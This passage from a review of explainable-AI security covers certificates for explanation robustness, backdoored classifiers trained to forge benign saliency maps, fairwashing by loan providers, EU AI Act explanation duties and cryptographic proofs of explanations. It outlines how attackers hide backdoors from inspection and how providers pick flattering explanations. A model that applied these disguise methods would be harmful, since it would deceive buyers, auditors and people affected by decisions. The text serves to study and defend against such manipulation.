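No change within this limit can push the gradient outside the range. With 20 such weights in a row, the top of the range would be 64% above the original gradient. In real networks, the range is also wider than necessary because the calculation combines worst cases that may never occur together.

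To rule out a particular false map, Wicker and colleagues take the possible map that comes closest to it. If even that one is too far away, no attack within the limit can succeed. The calculation costs about as much as four ordinary predictions. To obtain useful certificates, however, they had to train the network to keep the ranges narrow, with a penalty on their total width:

$$L + \alpha \sum_i (\overline{v}_i - \underline{v}_i)$$

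$\overline{v}_i$ and $\underline{v}_i$ are the upper and lower limits for feature $i$. Of the training methods tested, only this one produced certificates on all six datasets. On small chest X-rays, an ordinary network resisted the actual attacks well but could not get a useful certificate. The penalty reduced accuracy by 3% on the X-rays and 5% on small photographs of skin conditions, but not on the two financial datasets.

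The penalty also pushes the network towards a linear function, whose gradient is the same for every input. For one small network that recognises handwritten digits, Wicker and colleagues proved that no possible image could move the explanation into any corner. This may be partly because the explanation hardly changes with the image.

The training also made predictions provably more stable. Hahnemann and colleagues later found that training for stable predictions stabilised explanations too.

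The certificates of Wicker and colleagues apply to gradient-based explanations. In their 2024 review, Noppel and Wressnegger still listed guarantees for other explanation methods as an open problem. They also pointed out that a proof for the plain gradient may not hold for the maps people use in practice, which often use absolute values and combine the colour channels.

### Why certificates do not expose an altered model

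A guarantee about small input changes compares two explanations from the same model, so a model whose explanations are all misleading can satisfy it. The bank in the example by Anders and colleagues hid its discrimination behind a scoring rule whose gradient is the same for every applicant. The explanation therefore never changes, and the model meets every definition that limits such changes, even though its explanation hides the role of gender.

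A backdoored image classifier could still receive certificates that its explanation maps are stable under small changes to the image. A certificate for a clean photograph doesn't cover a patch trigger, which is a much larger change. A certificate for a triggered photograph would prove only that the forged map is stable.

The certificates for weight changes cover altered models only within a narrow range. On the medical images, Wicker and colleagues tested changes of up to 2.5% of each weight, but an attacker who controls training can make larger changes. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that, in principle, there will always be a classifier outside the certified range that corrupts the gradient.

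The range also has to start from weights the defender trusts. If an attacker supplied the model, a certificate computed on it covers only small changes to the attacker's weights. A buyer who had the honest weights could use those instead of the supplied model. The certificate may be more useful to a developer who wants to know whether small later changes, such as rounding the weights to save memory, could distort the explanations.

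## What a benign explanation is worth as evidence

Neither a repair nor a certificate tells a buyer whether a particular model contains a backdoor, so the buyer may still look to the model's explanations for reassurance. Suppose that every saliency map the buyer examines highlights a sensible part of the image. To conclude from this that the model has no backdoor, the buyer needs four premises:

- Faithfulness: the explanation method reports what the prediction depends on.
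- Visibility: an active backdoor therefore shows up in the explanation, and an analyst can recognise it.
- Coverage: the inspected inputs include the trigger.
- Identity: the explanation comes from the model that is actually in use.

If all four are true, benign maps rule out a backdoor. Each kind of attack makes at least one of them false.

| Attack | Premise that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor, inspected before release | Coverage | The test images contain no trigger |
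| Simple fooling, red herring, full disguise | Faithfulness | The weights produce a false map when the trigger is present |
| Composite attack | Faithfulness | Changes to the rest of the image produce the false map |
| Scaffolding | Faithfulness | A second rule answers the queries of LIME and SHAP |
| AIBA | Visibility | The trigger sits where a highlight looks normal |
| ReVeil | Identity | The backdoor regains its strength after the inspection |
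| Explanations from a substitute model | Identity | The provider explains one model and uses another |

Some attacks change neither the model nor the input. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* lists two of these among ten common attacks. In one, the attacker picks a biased sample of the data that the explanation method uses. In the other, the attacker replaces the explanation with one that still matches the model's predictions. Both require control over how the explanation is computed, which a provider has but an outsider usually doesn't.

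### Faithful maps that miss a backdoor

Even when every explanation is faithful, the explanations may not cover the inputs that activate a backdoor. On a clean stop sign, the backdoored traffic-sign detector of Gu and colleagues relies on the sign itself, so a faithful map highlights the sign. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that such explanations describe a model's behaviour only for a single prediction. An analyst who examines only clean images therefore doesn't learn how the detector treats images that contain the trigger.

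Random checks during use may not help much either. Suppose that one input in 100,000 contains the trigger and an analyst examines 1,000 inputs at random. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{1000} \approx 1\%$$

Even if the explanation method exposed every trigger in its inputs and never raised a false alarm, 1,000 benign maps would lower the chance of a backdoor only from 2% to 1.98%. The analyst would need about 300,000 maps for a 95% chance of including an input with the trigger. Detectors such as SentiNet avoid this problem by checking every input while the model is in use.

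### How much one map should change the odds

Now suppose that coverage is not a problem. The analyst has an input that contains the pattern, such as a stop sign with a yellow square, and wants to know whether the model has a backdoor that responds to it. The following numbers are invented. Before looking at the map, the analyst puts the chance of a backdoor at 2%. Without a backdoor, the map looks benign with a probability of 0.95, and otherwise it highlights the pattern or something else odd by accident. With an ordinary backdoor, the map looks benign with a probability of 0.3, because explanation methods sometimes miss a trigger. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a backdoor after a benign map:

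$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.3}{0.02 \times 0.3 + 0.98 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.006}{0.937} \approx 0.64\%$$

If every attacker disguises the backdoor well enough for its maps to look benign as often as an honest model's, the probability of a benign map from a backdoored model is 0.95 instead of 0.3, and the chance that the model is backdoored stays at 2%. If half of the attackers do so, that probability is the average of the two values, 0.625, and the chance falls to about 1.3%. The table also gives the result for a map that looks suspicious.

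| Attackers who disguise | Chance of a backdoor after a benign map | After a suspicious map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64% | 22% |
| Half | 1.3% | 13% |
| All | 2% | 2% |

If no attacker disguises the explanations, a suspicious map multiplies the chance of a backdoor by eleven, while a benign map divides it by about three. Explanations are therefore more useful for detecting a backdoor than for ruling one out.

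Examining more inputs with the trigger helps only against ordinary backdoors. If half of the attackers disguise their backdoors, then 1% of all models have a disguised backdoor and 98% have none. Both groups produce benign maps, so the chance of a backdoor never falls below 0.01/0.99, or about 1%, however many maps the analyst sees.

The quality of the explanation method can matter as much as disguise. When Lin and colleagues tested ordinary backdoors, replacing the region that Grad-CAM highlighted failed to restore the correct class for 12% of images on ResNet50 and 61% on VGG16. These rates only roughly approximate the probability that a map looks benign, since a map that shows part of the trigger might still make an analyst suspicious. Substituting them for 0.3 gives a chance of 0.26% on ResNet50 and 1.3% on VGG16. On VGG16, a benign map would be about as weak as evidence without any disguise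 as it was in the example where half of the attackers used disguise.

Forging an explanation also usually takes access to the training run or the finished weights, which many attackers do not have. If only one attacker in twenty could disguise a backdoor, a benign map would lower the chance of a backdoor to 0.71%, almost as low as if no attacker could. But an attacker who controls training and expects an inspection has little reason to leave out the disguise, since full disguise lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point in Noppel and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10.

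### Honest developers and deceived buyers

A benign map means different things to people in different positions. An honest developer looking for accidental faults has no opponent forging the evidence. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context, in which everyone involved wants the most informative explanation. Their examples are debugging, scientific research and a company that builds a skin cancer detector together with the doctors who will use it. They criticize explanations harshly in other settings but consider them useful here. Discovering that the horse classifier relied on a photographer's watermark is a typical success, because the fault appeared in ordinary images and nobody had tried to hide it.

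An explanation can refer only to the model's inputs. Bordt and colleagues describe a diagnostic model that receives a patient's age and blood pressure but not whether the patient smokes. The explanation might give age as the reason for a diagnosis when smoking caused the disease. It could be faithful to the model and still mislead a doctor about the disease.

Developers can also produce misleading explanations without meaning to. Some add a term to the training loss that rewards the model when its explanation maps highlight the object in an image instead of the background. Noppel and Wressnegger note that this closely resembles an attack on explanations, and ask whether such a model stops relying on the background or only produces better-looking maps. After this kind of training, the maps are no longer an independent check on what the model relies on. The developer would learn more by changing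 the background and seeing whether the predictions change.

A deceived buyer, by contrast, computes the maps on the purchased copy with a method of the buyer's choice, so the explanation does come from the model in use. It may still be unfaithful, because the seller may have trained the model to produce false maps. The buyer and the buyer's analysts want the same thing, so the situation looks cooperative, but the opponent tampered with the model before the sale. Explanation-aware backdoors matter most in this case, and a benign map is worth least.

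### Providers with something to hide

A provider that wants to hide how its model decides has more options than a dishonest seller, because it computes the explanations itself and shows only the results. In the usual example, a bank refuses someone a loan and the applicant suspects discrimination. Bordt and colleagues call this an adversarial context, because the bank benefits from an explanation that the applicant cannot use against it.

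The bank does not have to alter its model. *Fairwashing* searched for short lists of if-then rules that imitate an unfair model but look fairer than it is. The search minimised

$$(1-\beta)\,\text{disagreement} + \beta\,\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the model give different answers, and $K$ is the number of rules. Unfairness is the difference in the share who get a positive prediction between two groups, such as men and women. The weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much fairness and brevity count.

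The experiments used random forests that predicted income and criminal reoffending. For each of 12 settings, the search produced 50 rule lists. The researchers kept only the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, then chose the one that agreed with the model most often.

| Data | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the rule list | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
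| Reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks features by importance placed gender second for the income model and last for the rule list. On the reoffending data, race fell from fifth to thirteenth.

An auditor who can query the model might notice the substitution. On the reoffending data, the rule list gives a different answer from the model for a quarter of the people whose predictions it supposedly explains. An explanation of a single prediction is harder to challenge. In the income data, 2,634 women received a negative prediction and had close neighbours among whom the model's predictions were clearly unfair. With the heaviest weight on fairness, the search found a rule list for each woman that gave the same answer as the model and was completely fair among those neighbours. A woman who received only her own explanation would see a fair rule that matched her prediction.

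In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such rule lists also work for people outside the group the provider made them for, and carry over to other models. They conclude that fairwashing will be hard to detect in practice, and suggest measuring the risk by the range of unfairness among all the simple models that closely imitate the original. If that range is wide, a provider has a lot of room to choose a model that looks fair.

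A provider can get a similar effect with standard tools. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan if they belonged to that group, or if they had twice the income. Both statements might be true, and the bank would choose the one about income.

Bordt and colleagues measured how much room a provider has for such choices. They identify four things a provider can vary: the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model, and the reference data that some methods compare a person against. On a common credit dataset, they found more than 100 different "you would have received the loan if" explanations for each person. On an income dataset, four explanation methods gave clearly different scores for the same prediction by the same model. They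 could also hardly distinguish the SHAP scores of an accurate breast cancer classifier from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

They conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for its decisions, so nobody can prove that the provider chose the wrong explanation. This is convincing for a loan decision that depends on twenty related facts about a person, but it applies less to backdoors. If removing a yellow square changes the answer from "speed limit" back to "stop sign", the square determined the prediction, and an explanation that leaves it out is wrong.

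Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner who can query a model to ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women on the examiner's own data. This is good advice for detecting discrimination, which shows up in ordinary decisions. A backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger, and the examiner does not know the trigger, so direct tests would usually miss the backdoor too.

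### What EU law requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with explanations of high-risk AI systems. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 13* requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output. The instructions must describe the system's features for helping to explain its output, but only "where applicable". *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output with the tools available, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a system produces.

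The European Commission's text of *Article 86* lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment and employment, except critical infrastructure. It applies only where no other EU law already grants it.

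None of these articles prescribes an explanation method or a test of whether an explanation is faithful. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A flattering explanation that the deployer selected from a hundred candidates might look clear and meaningful but would defeat that purpose. The deployer may also be a deceived buyer who passes on a forged explanation in good faith.

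An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, because the amendment did not postpone its chapter. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not start until December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, so it is unclear whether anyone can already rely on the right.

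Older systems may escape these duties for longer. If a system is on the market before the rules for high-risk systems start to apply, the Act applies to its operators only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under a literal reading, a private bank could introduce a credit model in mid-2027, leave its design unchanged and never have to give its customers an explanation under Article 86, though other laws might still require one.

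The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office new powers over the systems it supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose models and those that are part of very large online platforms. The Office can order a company to provide access to a system and explain it, and the company can be fined for giving misleading information. That may deter outright lies, but it would be harder to punish a company for choosing the most favourable of several standard explanation methods.

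### Provenance and retraining

Evidence about a model's origin can help where explanations cannot. A provenance record states who trained the model, with what code and on what data. A digital signature shows whether the file has changed since the publisher signed it, so it would reveal that an intruder had swapped the file on a server. Neither shows that the publisher was honest, and even an honest publisher could sign a model without knowing that some of its training images were poisoned.

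Provenance mainly affects the chance of a backdoor before anyone looks at an explanation map. If a trustworthy provenance record lowered that chance from 2% to 0.5% in the invented example, it would lower it more than a benign map does when no attacker forges maps. Forged maps also would not weaken the evidence from the record.

Bordt and colleagues consider a stronger check, in which an examiner with the source code and training data can independently retrain the system. This removes a backdoor unless it is also in the data.

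Comparing the two networks' maps would reveal little, because models without backdoors can have different explanations even when their predictions are similar. Bordt and colleagues found different SHAP scores for a linear model and a random forest that agreed on 94% of predictions in a diabetes dataset, even for a patient on whom the two agreed. Comparing predictions is more promising, since a trigger would change the output of only one network, but most disagreements would not come from triggers. If two clean models disagree on 6% of inputs and one input in 100,000 contains a trigger, the examiner would have to check about 6,000 disagreements to find one attack. A buyer who can retrain might do better to use the new network instead of the old one.

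### Proof of how a provider computed an explanation

A bank that keeps its model secret could make decisions with one model and explain them with another, or adjust LIME's settings to suit each customer. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, use cryptography to prevent both. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Before any customer applies, the bank publishes a commitment to its model. This is a short string that does not reveal the weights but fits only those weights. The bank fixes LIME's settings in the same way or makes them public.
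2. The customer sends an application and a random number. Together with a secret number to which the bank has also committed, this determines the altered copies that LIME will use, so neither side can choose them.
3. The bank returns its decision, the LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the bank carried out the stated calculation with the committed weights, and reveals nothing else about them.
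4. The customer's software checks the proof.

Proving every step of LIME would take too long, so Yadav and colleagues use a shortcut for the linear fit. LIME looks for the weights $w$ of a linear model that minimise a loss $\ell(w)$. Optimisation theory provides a second function $g$, the dual, whose value at any permitted point $(u, v)$ is never above the smallest possible loss $\ell(w^*)$. Therefore

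$$\ell(w) - \ell(w^*) \le \ell(w) - g(u, v)$$

If the difference on the right is tiny, the bank's solution must be close to the best one. The proof only has to show that this difference is small, without repeating the search.

Yadav and colleagues tested the protocol on three datasets about income and credit. For neural networks and ordinary LIME with 300 altered copies, the bank needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the customer needed about 0.12 seconds to check it. A variant called BorderLIME first looks for the nearest point where the decision changes and explains the model there. Its proofs took 4.85 minutes to produce and 0.30 seconds to check. Converting the weights to a format that the proof system accepts reduced accuracy by about 1%.

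Yadav and colleagues tested tiny networks, with two layers of 16 neurons and at most 23 input features. They did not test image classifiers, which have far more weights and inputs and so could require much more computation.

The proof shows that the decision and the explanation came from the same committed model. It would also stop a bank from substituting a fair-looking rule list for the promised LIME explanation. But it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the model. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can train a model to give harmless explanations for biased predictions, and that their system cannot prevent this. A bank could commit to a network altered by the Makrut attack and then correctly prove that it got the misleading explanation by running LIME as promised. It could also try many LIME settings before committing and keep the ones that make its model look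 good.

Yadav and colleagues point to zero-knowledge proofs of training, developed by other researchers, as a way to rule out altered training. Such a proof could show that the weights came from a stated procedure with an ordinary loss, so that no hidden loss term controlled the explanations, but it would not show that the training data were clean.

A contractor might even satisfy a proof of training with the batch-poisoning attack that Noppel describes, which alters images so that an ordinary loss imitates the attacker's. That attack failed when the batch order or the graphics card changed, but a contractor who runs the training controls both. The proof would then be valid, and the buyer would have to examine the images to find the manipulation.
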